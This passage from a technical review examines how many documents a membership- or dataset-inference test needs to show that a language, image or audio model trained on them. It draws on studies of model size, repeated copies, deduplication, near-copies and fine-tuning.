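3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. Compute the target model's loss on the text and find the height of each curve at that value.
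5. Divide the first height by the second:

Λ(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

A ratio above 1 favours membership. Suppose the average loss on a text is 2.95 for models that trained on it and 3.00 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.94, the ratio is 2.0, meaning that loss is twice as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that did not. LiRA makes a separate comparison for each text, so a text does not look like a member merely because it is easy to predict.

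LiRA improves with more reference models. On a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC was 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64, at which a corpus-level test would need about 110 and 29 texts in each group, respectively. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. RMIA, an attack that also compares each text with a large sample of other texts, reached an AUC of 0.643 with four reference models, which corresponds to about 46 texts in each group, but had levelled off at 0.658 by 64 reference models.

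Outsiders cannot train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these results are best read as an estimate of what a tester could achieve with nearly ideal reference models.

### More parameters, same data

In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained every size of model once on about 8.3 million texts (roughly 3.3 billion tokens). The share of members that LiRA identified at a given false-positive rate rose steadily with model size. When they repeated the experiment with 16 random seeds, which changed the order of the training data, the results varied more for larger models, especially at low false-positive rates.

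Larger models may be easier to test because their losses vary less from run to run, rather than because training on a text lowers its loss by more. For three texts that Hayes and colleagues examined closely, the loss fell as the models grew, but the gap in loss between models that had and had not trained on the text barely changed. If the gap stays the same and LiRA still does better on larger models, the spread of the losses must have shrunk. Three texts are too few to establish this, but either a larger gap or a smaller spread would raise the effect size.

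LiRA often classified the same text differently depending on which training run produced the target model. Across 64 target models with 140 million parameters, it gave the average member a 0.54 probability of membership, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between models. This variation affects a corpus-level test less, because fluctuations in different texts partly cancel out.

Real training runs rarely resemble this experiment, in which the smallest model had about 330 tokens per parameter and the largest had about three.

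### Data that grow with the model

Developers often choose the amount of training data based on the model's size. The well-known Chinchilla rule, named after the model it was introduced with, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. Hayes and colleagues followed this rule in another set of single-pass runs. The last column of the table shows their AUCs converted into sample sizes for a corpus-level test, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

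| Parameters | Training texts | AUC of LiRA | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 | about 110 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 | about 66 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 | about 23 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 | about 27 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 | about 25 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 | about 440 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 | about 39 |
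| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 | about 350 |

The number of texts needed varied nearly twentyfold across model sizes, with no steady trend. Hayes and colleagues had expected success to stay roughly constant, since data and parameters grew together. The formula Morris and colleagues fitted to their own experiments implies the same, because it depends only on the ratio of dataset size to model capacity.

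Part of the reason may be that each text's share of the training varies with model size, even when the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. Every model processed 128 texts per update, so the smallest made about 4,000 updates and the largest about 400,000. This could explain why the largest model was harder to test than the medium-sized ones, but not why the AUC dropped to 0.547 at 489 million parameters and recovered to 0.654 at 604 million. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, and that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give more stable results.

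The learning rate can matter as much as size. A model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.678 after a single pass over 7 million texts. In a ten-pass run with the same model and texts, the AUC after the first pass was only 0.573, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to the different learning rates in the two runs. A corpus-level test would need about 29 texts per group at the first AUC and 180 at the second. Changing the shape of the learning-rate schedule within a single-pass run had little effect, with AUCs between 0.660 and 0.676.

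To isolate the effect of corpus size, Hayes and colleagues also trained 140-million-parameter models on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, again in one pass. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. The decline beyond a million fits the dilution account. With 50,000 texts, the model gets only about 390 updates, so it may not have trained long enough to retain much. Duan and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall across the checkpoints of most of the Pythia models they tested. The rise matters little in practice for large commercial models, because their developers use far more than the three tokens per parameter that a million C4 texts provide here.

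### Pooled tests on Pythia models

The Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing them is close to an experiment that varies model size while keeping the data fixed. Maini and colleagues applied dataset inference to versions with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. As the models grew, more of the p-values for the subsets of the Pile fell below 0.1. The same trend appeared with 500 texts, for models trained on either the original Pile or a version without duplicates. Maini and colleagues attribute the trend to stronger memorisation in larger models.

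When the number of texts is fixed, a smaller p-value means a larger measured difference, so the larger models should need fewer documents. But a larger model might also be more sensitive to unintended differences between the training and validation texts, and a p-value cannot distinguish this from the effect of training on the texts.

Puerto and colleagues reported AUCs for collections, which are easier to convert into sample sizes. The table gives their results for 500 documents, with the standard deviation over five runs.

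| Source | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.718 ± 0.122 | 0.943 ± 0.025 |
| HackerNews | 0.686 ± 0.267 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |
| FreeLaw | 0.511 ± 0.106 | 0.551 ± 0.126 |
| GitHub | 0.479 ± 0.069 | 0.497 ± 0.088 |

On arXiv, the AUC for a single paragraph rose from 0.509 with the smaller model to 0.557 with the larger one. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 4,600 papers with the smaller model, by the same calculation that gave 620 for the larger. This estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1,600 to 26,000 if the AUC is within one standard deviation of its average. On Wikipedia, the AUC rose from about 0.65 to 0.844, reducing the number of articles needed from roughly 10,000 to 1,500.

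The other sources in the table show no clear gain. For GitHub, the paragraph AUC was 0.494 at both sizes, which is close to chance, so even the larger model produced no signal to pool. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model of similar size from another family, had an AUC of 0.608 on arXiv but 0.774 on HackerNews, higher than the AUC of either Pythia model. These differences make it risky to predict a sample size from parameter count alone.

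### OLMo 2 from 1 to 32 billion parameters

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues extended the comparison to newer and larger models, testing post-trained versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Averaged over 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, the AUC for a single text was 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61 respectively. Among the attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, the average rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, and by only another 0.01 at 32 billion. The AUC of the best attack trained on labelled examples fell from 0.71 at 13 billion to 0.69 at 32 billion.

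The averages combine kinds of text with very different results. The table gives the AUC of the zlib score for text from each training stage.

| Stage | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Mid-training | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Post-training | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from mid-training text. Its plateau may be partly a ceiling effect, because half of the mid-training average comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the zlib score had already reached an AUC of 0.99 at 32 billion parameters. The pretraining AUC rose by 0.02 from 1 to 7 billion parameters and by another 0.02 from 13 to 32 billion. These gains are hard to interpret, because each pretraining source supplied only 150 to 270 texts on each side of the comparison, and chance alone could shift the average by about 0.03.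 Taken at face value, the pretraining figures imply that detection requires about 200 texts per group for the smallest model and 80 for the largest.

The pattern across stages is also misleading, because it largely reflects the type of data. Shi and colleagues found that the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on three curated sets of mathematics problems and 0.59 on all other text. AUCs were only 0.57 for mathematics from web pages and 0.61 for mathematics from a question-and-answer forum, so the subject did not explain the higher average. Without the three curated sets, the difference in AUC between the easiest and hardest stages fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

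Repetition doesn't readily explain why curated problems are easier to detect than web pages. Problems in one curated set appeared 1.5 times on average in the training data and had an AUC of 0.74, while web pages that appeared nine times had an AUC of 0.62. Any reworded versions that the counts missed could still have made the problems easier to detect.

A corpus-level test needs about 120 texts per group when the average AUC is 0.59, but only about five when it is 0.86. Increasing model size from 1 to 32 billion parameters reduces the requirement much less, from about 79 texts to 25 for the better attacks. Knowing how detectable that kind of text is therefore helps a tester more than knowing the model's size.

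Training data can also be easier to detect in a newer model of the same size. On GSM8K, the five best attacks averaged 0.87 on OLMo 2 7B and 0.97 on OLMo 3 7B, which matches their average on OLMo 2 32B. Shi and colleagues think OLMo 3 probably memorises more.

### Sample counts for image and audio generators

Studies of image and audio generators report minimum sample counts directly. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues tested 11 models that generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. All had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images. They compared equal numbers of training and validation images and recorded how many training images a t-test needed to reach a p-value of 0.01.

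Their main scores use these models' ability to predict an image with or without its label. For two of the three families, they measured how much the label improved the prediction. Unlike dataset inference for text, the method simply adds up the scores, so it needs no extra images to estimate weights. They also ran a version that used only the model's loss.

| Family | Parameters | Images needed, best scores | Images needed, loss only |
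|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 310M, 600M, 1.0B, 2.1B | 100, 20, 7, 4 | 3,000, 1,000, 300, 40 |
| RAR | 261M, 462M, 955M, 1.5B | 80, 30, 20, 8 | 800, 400, 80, 40 |
| MAR | 208M, 478M, 942M | 2,000, 600, 300 | 6,000, 3,000, 2,000 |

The number of images needed falls with model size in every row. The RAR and MAR comparisons are the cleanest, since every model in those families trained for 400 epochs. The larger VAR models trained for 350 epochs and the smaller ones for 200, which probably exaggerates the effect of size. The RAR results fit the sample-size formula fairly well. With loss alone, the AUC for one image rose from 0.549 to 0.744, for which the formula predicts a 28-fold reduction in the number of images. The measured reduction was 20-fold.

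Architecture mattered even more than size. At about a billion parameters, detection with the best scores took 7 images for VAR, 20 for RAR and 300 for MAR. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute MAR's resistance to a component that works like a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Detection took at least 200 images for full diffusion models, even with attacks designed for them. With loss alone, it took more than 20,000 for seven of the eight diffusion models tested.

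For audio generators, the number of samples needed for detection shows no consistent relationship with model size. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) tested four models that also differ in design and training data, and required an average p-value of at most 0.01 for detection.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Samples needed |
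|---|---|---|---|
| FIGARO | 88M | 176,000 music files | 300 |
| AudioGen | 285M | 4,000 hours | 900 |
| TANGO | 866M | 46,000 clips | 20 |
| AudioLDM2 | 1.5B | 29,500 hours | 300 |

The largest and smallest models needed the same number of samples. TANGO needed by far the fewest, which Proboszcz and colleagues link to its small training set. The comparison covers only four models, which differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of size or of data. It shows that a larger model may need more samples than a smaller one from a different family.

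### When model and corpus grow together

The largest RAR image model has 5.7 times as many parameters as the smallest, and detection required a tenth as many images. For MAR, a 4.5-fold increase in parameters reduced the number almost sevenfold. Both results roughly fit a rule in which the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the parameter count raised to the power 1.3. By that rule, a model ten times as large would need about one twentieth as many.

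If the corpus also grows tenfold, the two dilution rules from the previous section multiply the requirement by 10 or by 100, for a net result of either half as many documents or five times as many. These calculations combine results from image models trained on the same data hundreds of times with rules that nobody has tested directly on text. They cannot predict a sample size for a large language model or show whether detection takes more or fewer documents when the model and corpus both grow.

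No published study appears to have measured the power of a corpus-level test on a language model of frontier size with known training data. Companies that build such models seldom disclose their training data, and Kowalczuk and colleagues met the same obstacle with image models trained on more than a billion images. Banaei and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on a model with one billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is larger and has public training data, but Shi and colleagues measured how well attacks detect single texts in it, so the sample sizes needed to detect a collection are still estimates from a formula.

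## Repetition: copies and epochs

A model can train on the same text more than once for two reasons. The corpus may contain several copies, because websites reprint articles, mirror each other's pages and quote the same passages. The developer may also train for several epochs, which repeats every text in the dataset. Both add exposures, but an extra copy gives one text a larger share of the training stream, while an extra epoch lengthens training without changing any text's share. Most developers remove duplicates before training, which reduces copies but not epochs.

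### From one copy to 32

In the twin experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, with about 100 pairs at each level, and another 40 papers 32 times. The last two columns of the table give the number of pairs needed for 80 per cent power at their effect sizes, first using the normal formula and then using an exact calculation for a t-test.

| Copies | Average contrast (nats per token) | Effect size | Members flagged at 1% FPR | Pairs, normal formula | Pairs, t-test |
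|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% | 2 | 4 |

The contrast was 0.3281 nats per token with 16 copies and 0.7258 with 32. At 32 copies, this makes each token about twice as probable. In a fitted curve, the effect grew as the number of copies to the power 1.00 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04), so each copy added about the same amount, between 0.020 and 0.023 nats per token. The effect showed no sign of levelling off by 32 copies, though it must eventually, because a text's loss cannot fall below zero.

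Eight copies raised the contrast almost sevenfold, but they also nearly doubled its standard deviation, from about 0.038 to 0.072, because repetition affects some papers more than others. The standardized effect size therefore grew less than the contrast did, and the number of pairs needed fell 13-fold instead of the 47-fold expected with a constant standard deviation.

The normal formula is unreliable for the smallest samples because it assumes that the tester already knows the spread of the scores. With three pairs and an effect size of 1.50, a t-test has a power of about 53 per cent, not 80. The t-test also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with four pairs. A tester who relies only on the coin flips needs at least five pairs, however strong the signal is, because with four, all the differences would point towards training by luck 6 per cent of the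 time, above the 5 per cent cut-off.

The detection rates for single papers are also rough because there are only about 100 held-out papers at each level. The threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate depends on one or two of those papers, and at eight copies or more it depends on the single highest score. Even with a detection rate of 79 per cent, only 13 per cent of flagged papers are members when one candidate in 500 is a member, compared with 81 per cent when one in 20 is.

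Two smaller groups of documents suggest that the proportional growth isn't limited to those papers. In 60 pairs, Banaei and colleagues placed all four copies within 1 per cent of the run, and the contrast was 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for copies spread over the whole run. They also inserted Wikipedia pages that were already in the training data, comparing each with a similar page that got no further exposure. One additional copy raised the contrast by 0.0164 and four raised it by 0.0669. The increase from one copy was only slightly below the 0.018 for new Wikipedia pages, so earlier exposures had not eliminated the effect of another.

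Repetition also makes a close reference model less important. With one exposure and no reference model, a test needed around 2,700 documents in each group because texts differ in difficulty. Eight copies make the training effect about seven times as large but don't change those differences. If the papers vary in difficulty as much as the whole mixture did, the test needs only about 50 documents per group.

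The best score without a reference depends on the number of copies. *Hubble* inserted obscure book passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. At four copies, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.62 and mean loss had an AUC of 0.556, so a test would need about 66 passages per group with Min-K%++ and 310 with mean loss. At 256 copies, mean loss separated the groups perfectly, while Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.949, down from a higher value at fewer copies.

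### Repeated passes over the data

Hayes and colleagues also used LiRA to measure the effect of epochs. In one comparison, they kept the total amount of training fixed by training a 44-million-parameter model either once on 2.2 million texts or twice on half of them. The AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two, so a corpus-level test would need about 66 texts per group for the single-pass model and 14 for the two-pass model.

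The trace's effect size was 2.1 times as large with two passes as with one. Each text also made up twice as large a share of the training stream, so the result fits the idea that a text's frequency relative to the corpus determines how well a model memorises it.

In a longer run, a model with 140 million parameters trained on 7 million texts for ten epochs, and the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. Each text's share of the training stream stayed the same throughout, so the AUC would not have changed if it depended on share alone.

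Part of this rise comes from the learning rate, which was still high at the end of the first epoch. In the ten-pass run, the requirement fell from 180 texts per group after the first epoch to nine after the tenth. The complete single-pass run described earlier required about 29, and the drop from 29 to nine is a better guide for comparing two finished models.

The trace grew much faster with less data. When the same kind of model trained on about 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. The second pass multiplied the effect size by about four. The model made only 4,096 updates in its first pass, so it was probably still learning basic patterns of language for much of that time. The first exposure may therefore have left an unusually weak trace.

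In the two-pass run, the share of members flagged at very low false-positive rates was no higher after the second pass than after the first, and at some rates it was lower. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in the ten-epoch run. An extra epoch therefore did little to help someone show that a developer trained on one particular text, but the higher AUC would still help a test that averages scores over many texts.

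### What deduplication removes

The simplest form of deduplication deletes exact copies. A common method for finding near-copies splits each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five tokens, then divides the number of sequences two texts share by the number found in either. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, which a technique called MinHash estimates quickly for huge collections. The developer chooses a threshold, often 0.8, and keeps only one text from each group whose similarity exceeds it.

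The Pythia models seem well suited to measuring the effect, because their developers trained one set on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Duan and colleagues found lower AUCs for the models trained on deduplicated data. When Maini and colleagues ran dataset inference tests with 500 texts, more p-values fell below 0.1 for the models trained on the original data. Both results agree with the twin experiment on the direction of the effect.

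However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of copies. The developers trained both sets of models for the same number of steps. Because the deduplicated corpus was smaller, the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, as Wang and colleagues note. A text without duplicates therefore appeared more often in the deduplicated run. These extra passes would partly hide the benefit of removing copies.

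*AttenMIA* (2026), which describes an attack based on a model's internal attention patterns, reports mostly negligible differences in the attack's performance between the standard and deduplicated Pythia models on GitHub and HackerNews text. On deduplicated models, the attack flagged 97.3 per cent of GitHub members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Such a high rate on text the models saw so few times suggests that members and non-members also differed in some other way, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of copies.

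Hayes and colleagues compared C4 with a deduplicated version, treating texts that began with the same long string as copies. The AUC was 0.683 before deduplication and 0.680 after. But deduplication reduced C4 only from 364.6 million to 350.5 million texts, so each remaining text had previously appeared about 1.04 times on average. If the trace is proportional to the number of copies, removing the extra copies should lower the AUC only to about 0.677. The small observed change is consistent with that prediction.

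A corpus-level test depends on how often the suspect texts themselves were duplicated. Suppose a tenth of the newspaper's articles had ten copies each in the raw data and the rest had one. The average is 1.9 exposures per article, and deduplication reduces it to one. Under the proportional rule, the average shift falls by almost half, and the newspaper needs up to 3.6 times as many articles. If the newspaper had published only on its own website, deduplication would make no difference.

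Near-copies can survive deduplication. In an article of 100 tokens, changing three well-separated words lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.73, so a filter set at 0.8 keeps both versions. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how near-copies affect membership scores. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on different combinations of 200 news articles and their naturally occurring near-copies, such as syndicated versions.

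Liu and colleagues set LiRA's threshold for each article using models that had trained on neither the article nor its relatives, aiming for a 1 per cent false-positive rate. When a model had trained on a near-copy but not on the article, LiRA flagged the article 99.7 per cent of the time. They then removed near-copies above a similarity of 0.8, retrained the models and used a simple loss threshold meant to give 5 per cent false positives. This threshold flagged 92 per cent of the articles the models had not trained on when their remaining relatives had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99 per cent when the similarity was between 0.7 and 0.8. Paraphrases that shared the meaning but few of the words produced a false-positive rate of only 10 per cent.

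Fine-tuning leaves much stronger traces than a single pass through a pretraining corpus, so near-copies should have a smaller effect in the same direction for most pretraining text. Training on the exact article still raised its score when a near-copy was present, so the effects of exact and near copies add up. A newspaper whose stories run in dozens of partner papers may get a positive result even if the developer never collected anything from the newspaper's website. The test can show that the developer used the stories, but not which version.

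### Counting exact copies in public corpora

Most researchers choose the number of copies in an experiment. Nik Khah instead counted existing copies, using a public index that finds every exact occurrence of a phrase in the pretraining corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The phrases were short sentences from the middle of each of the six novels mentioned earlier.

One analysis used mean loss from OLMo 2 1B to separate 162 of these sentences from 115 non-members. Nearly all the non-members were sentences from the same books with one word replaced by a near-synonym, after a check that the exact new wording never occurred in the index. Another analysis used 12 famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies, and similar one-word edits.

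| Sentences | Copies in the corpus | AUC of mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-book | 1–9 | 0.66 |
| Mid-book | 10–99 | 0.59 |
| Mid-book | 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | 0.83 |

Detection did not improve as the number of copies rose from one to a thousand. If anything, the AUC fell, although the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Only the famous lines had a noticeably higher AUC, and with 12 of them the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

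The comparison between OLMo 2 and Pythia models described earlier also used mid-book sentences, and within each novel it found only a weak correlation of −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters. Comparing the six novels gave −0.94, but six books are too few to tell memorisation from a general difference in how well the two models predict each author's style. The comparison was possible for ordinary sentences because their counts in the two corpora were only weakly related. The famous lines were all more common in the OLMo 2 corpus, and by more similar ratios, so the method could not separate the effect of repetition from that of fame.

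### Does the flat result contradict the linear one?

The twin experiment's figure of 0.02 nats per token for each copy cannot apply to copies scattered across all of pretraining. If it did, a hundred copies would add 2 nats, when the median loss of the mid-book sentences was only 4.23, and the more heavily copied sentences would have been easy to detect, which they were not. The figure comes from the last 50 billion tokens of training, after OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion.

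The size of the corpus may explain much of the difference. If detection depends on frequency relative to corpus size, 100 copies in 4 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 12 in the 500 billion tokens of the larger *Hubble* corpus. For the 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* model, mean loss had an AUC of only 0.552 on book passages with 16 copies, so a nearly flat result up to 100 copies is expected. By the same conversion, the famous lines correspond to about 150 copies, and their AUC of 0.83 falls between the *Hubble* results of 0.730 at 64 copies and 0.999 at 256. The band from 100 to 999 copies fits less well, because its upper end should have shown a clear rise.

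Sentence length and the lack of a close reference may account for the rest. If the loss of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a 16-token sentence has a standard deviation of about 0.75 nats, and detecting a training effect of 0.02 nats would take thousands of sentences. Using a twin as the reference would remove most of that variation. With a twin, the first 16 tokens of an arXiv paper gave an AUC of 0.587, which is enough for a corpus-level test with about 130 papers per group. A Pythia model is a much poorer reference for OLMo 2 because it differs in its training data and in how it divides text into tokens.

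Another problem with the one-word edits is that each edited sentence shares all its other words with the original. Training on the original probably makes both more predictable, as Liu and colleagues found for near-copies of news articles, so part of the effect of copying cancels out. The original word also tends to fit better than a substitute. Nik Khah found that the original had the lower loss in more than 90 per cent of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, and the gap was about as large for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. An AUC of 0.60 in this comparison can arise without memorisation.

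The counts are also imperfect because they miss copies with different punctuation or line breaks. Most copies of a mid-book sentence come from copies of the whole book, which expose the model to every sentence equally. Some differences in count between sentences in the same novel may therefore reflect formatting rather than exposure, which would weaken any correlation.

The flat result still holds for short sentences, mean loss and copies spread over trillions of tokens, and a tester working under those conditions should expect little from a few dozen copies. It is weaker evidence that a text must be famous to be detected. *Hubble* assigned copies at random to passages from little-known books, and 256 copies were enough for almost perfect detection at both model sizes. Its 1-billion-parameter models also memorised popular and unpopular books about equally well, and its 8-billion-parameter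 models memorised popular ones only slightly better.

Larger models may also respond to fewer copies. For OLMo 2 13B, the gap between original and edited sentences increased with the number of copies (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.04), while the smaller models showed no such trend. The result depends partly on the same 12 famous lines, but all three models scored those lines, so fame alone does not explain why only the largest model showed the trend.

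Fame is still a problem for the newspaper. If a few of its published articles are famous, quotations of them may be in the training data even if the developer excluded the archive, whereas its unpublished articles cannot have been quoted anywhere. Leaving out widely quoted articles would remove some of the test's strongest signals, but the remaining articles would provide better evidence that the developer used the archive itself.

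## Fine-tuning, and training that comes later

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, because each text has a larger share of the training and little other training comes afterwards. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned models for three epochs on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens, in batches of 16. Each text made up a sixteenth of three of the 1,875 updates, and on average only about 310 updates came after its last appearance. In OLMo 2's mid-training run, by contrast, a document that fills one chunk makes up only 1/512 of a single update.

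If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the tester also has a good reference, since the two models differ only by the fine-tuning. In the twin experiment, the checkpoint from before mid-training was a poor reference because the model then trained on another 50 billion tokens, whereas the fine-tuning set of Ilić and colleagues has 1.3 million. Subtracting the base model's scores also removes any trace left by pretraining, so the test can only show whether the developer used the texts for fine-tuning.

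### Pooled tests after further training

Puerto and colleagues found that further training made collections much easier to detect, even without a reference model. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for four more epochs on documents from the Pile's validation set, which served as members, and took non-members from the Pile's test set. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

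| Source | Paragraph AUC, before | 500 documents, before | Paragraph AUC, after | 500 documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.534 | 0.665 | 0.577 | 0.997 |
| GitHub | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.559 | 0.885 |
| arXiv | 0.509 | 0.718 | 0.587 | 1.000 |

The paper describes the training runs for Wikipedia and GitHub but not one for arXiv, so the last row is harder to interpret.

Single paragraphs remained hard to classify, but classifying collections of 100 Wikipedia articles gave an AUC above 0.9. By the calculation used earlier for pretraining data, a test would need about 200 articles for 80 per cent power, down from roughly 10,000 before the extra training. For GitHub, it would need about 1,100 files, where previously there was no signal to pool.

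The signal was stronger still in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that Puerto and several co-authors had fine-tuned on question-answering datasets. A single question had an AUC of 0.793, and collections of 20 questions reached 0.993. By the pooling formula, those 20 questions provided about as much signal as nine independent ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the comparison set, which had only ten questions. The result depends on the member and non-member questions coming from the same mix of datasets, because a difference in format could also separate them.

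Puerto and colleagues report that, when they mixed non-members into the collections, the method still classified them as members at 20 per cent "contamination" and was correct half the time at 50 per cent. They don't define which questions count as contamination or which verdict is correct for a half-used collection, so the result is weak evidence about partial use. If the developer had used half of the questions, a test would need about 37 per group, according to the formula for partial use.

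### The base model as a reference

Ilić and colleagues argue that most of the evidence lies where the fine-tuned model's predictions are wrong. When a model trains on a token to which it assigns probability p, the update raises that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. Training therefore has little effect on tokens the model already predicts well. The score of a token with probability 0.10 rises 18 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.95.

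Their error-zone score uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the actual one. At each of these positions, it takes the log-probability of the actual token under the fine-tuned model and subtracts the log-probability under the base model. It then divides the sum of the increases, P, by the sum of the decreases, N:

EZ = P / N

For changes of +0.6, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1, the increases total P = 0.9 and the decreases total N = 0.3, so P/N = 3. If a corpus-level test averaged this ratio, one text with a tiny N could dominate the average. Averaging P/(P + N) would be safer, because it ranks texts in the same order but cannot exceed 1.

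The table shows AUCs for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The numbers in brackets show how many texts a corpus-level test would need in each group.

| Fine-tuning data | Mean loss | Reference ratio | Error-zone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 0.553 (350) | 0.623 (63) | 0.771 (11) |
| XSum (news) | 0.579 (160) | 0.799 (9) | 0.840 (6) |
| AG News (short news) | 0.691 (25) | 0.844 (6) | 0.961 (2) |

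Using a reference model reduces the number of texts needed at least fourfold in every row. The reference doesn't have to be the exact base model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the error-zone score had an AUC of 0.895 with the true base model as reference, 0.864 with a copy fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, and 0.789 with a much smaller related model. These AUCs correspond to about four, five and ten texts per group.

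The method of fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of score. On XSum, the error-zone score had an AUC of at least 0.993 for all three fully fine-tuned models. With LoRA, the AUC was 0.553 for the smallest GPT-2 model, and a test would need about 350 texts per group. The AUC was 0.835 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model (about seven texts per group) and 0.840 for Llama 2 (about six). Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so some of the difference may reflect weaker training rather than protection by LoRA.

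They also varied the size of the fine-tuning set, using LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Texts in fine-tuning set | Mean loss | Reference ratio | Error-zone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 (140) | 0.684 (27) | 0.870 (5) |
| 50,000 | 0.562 (250) | 0.629 (57) | 0.797 (9) |
| 250,000 | 0.542 (560) | 0.595 (110) | 0.724 (17) |

With 25 times as much fine-tuning data, a test needs only about four times as many texts. The square-root dilution rule would predict 25 times as many, and the proportional rule 625 times. The difference may arise because the larger set also gave the model 25 times as many updates, and the shortest run may have ended before the model had retained much from each text. This result comes from one model and one kind of text, but it suggests that neither rule for pretraining corpora carries over to fine-tuning sets.

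A tester can also learn how to combine many signals before seeing the disputed texts. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten public models on three text collections, which gave them as many known members and non-members as they wanted. They then trained a small classifier on 154 features per token, most of which describe how a fine-tuned model's predictions differ from its base model's.

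The classifier had an average AUC of 0.908 on seven models and four datasets that it had not seen in combination, compared with 0.760 for the reference ratio and 0.622 for mean loss. These averages correspond to roughly four, 12 and 64 texts per group. The classifier also had AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972 on three models with different architectures from the ones it was trained on.

For dataset inference, this could remove the need to estimate weights from the disputed texts, so the newspaper could use all its articles in the final test. But it would need both models' raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services seldom provide.

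Some fine-tuning data are harder to detect. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.59 on one set of conversations used in the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 and 0.62 on another. A test would need about 120 conversations per group for the first set and about 66 for the second. For a set of preference data, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, so there was no signal to pool.

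These datasets are large, with about 862,000 example conversations and 372,000 preference pairs for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Preference training aims to make one answer more probable relative to another, which need not make either more probable overall. The attacks didn't use the base model as a reference, though doing so might have revealed more.

### How a trace fades

Developers often continue training a model after it has processed the suspect text. To track how the trace of that text changes, Banaei and colleagues compared the new model with its twin at 24 checkpoints spaced 1,000 updates apart.

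The effect of a document jumped when the model read it, then declined over later updates. Averaged over documents from all parts of the run, 68 per cent of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000 (25 to 34 billion tokens). These percentages are upper limits because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the document, when some of the effect had already gone.

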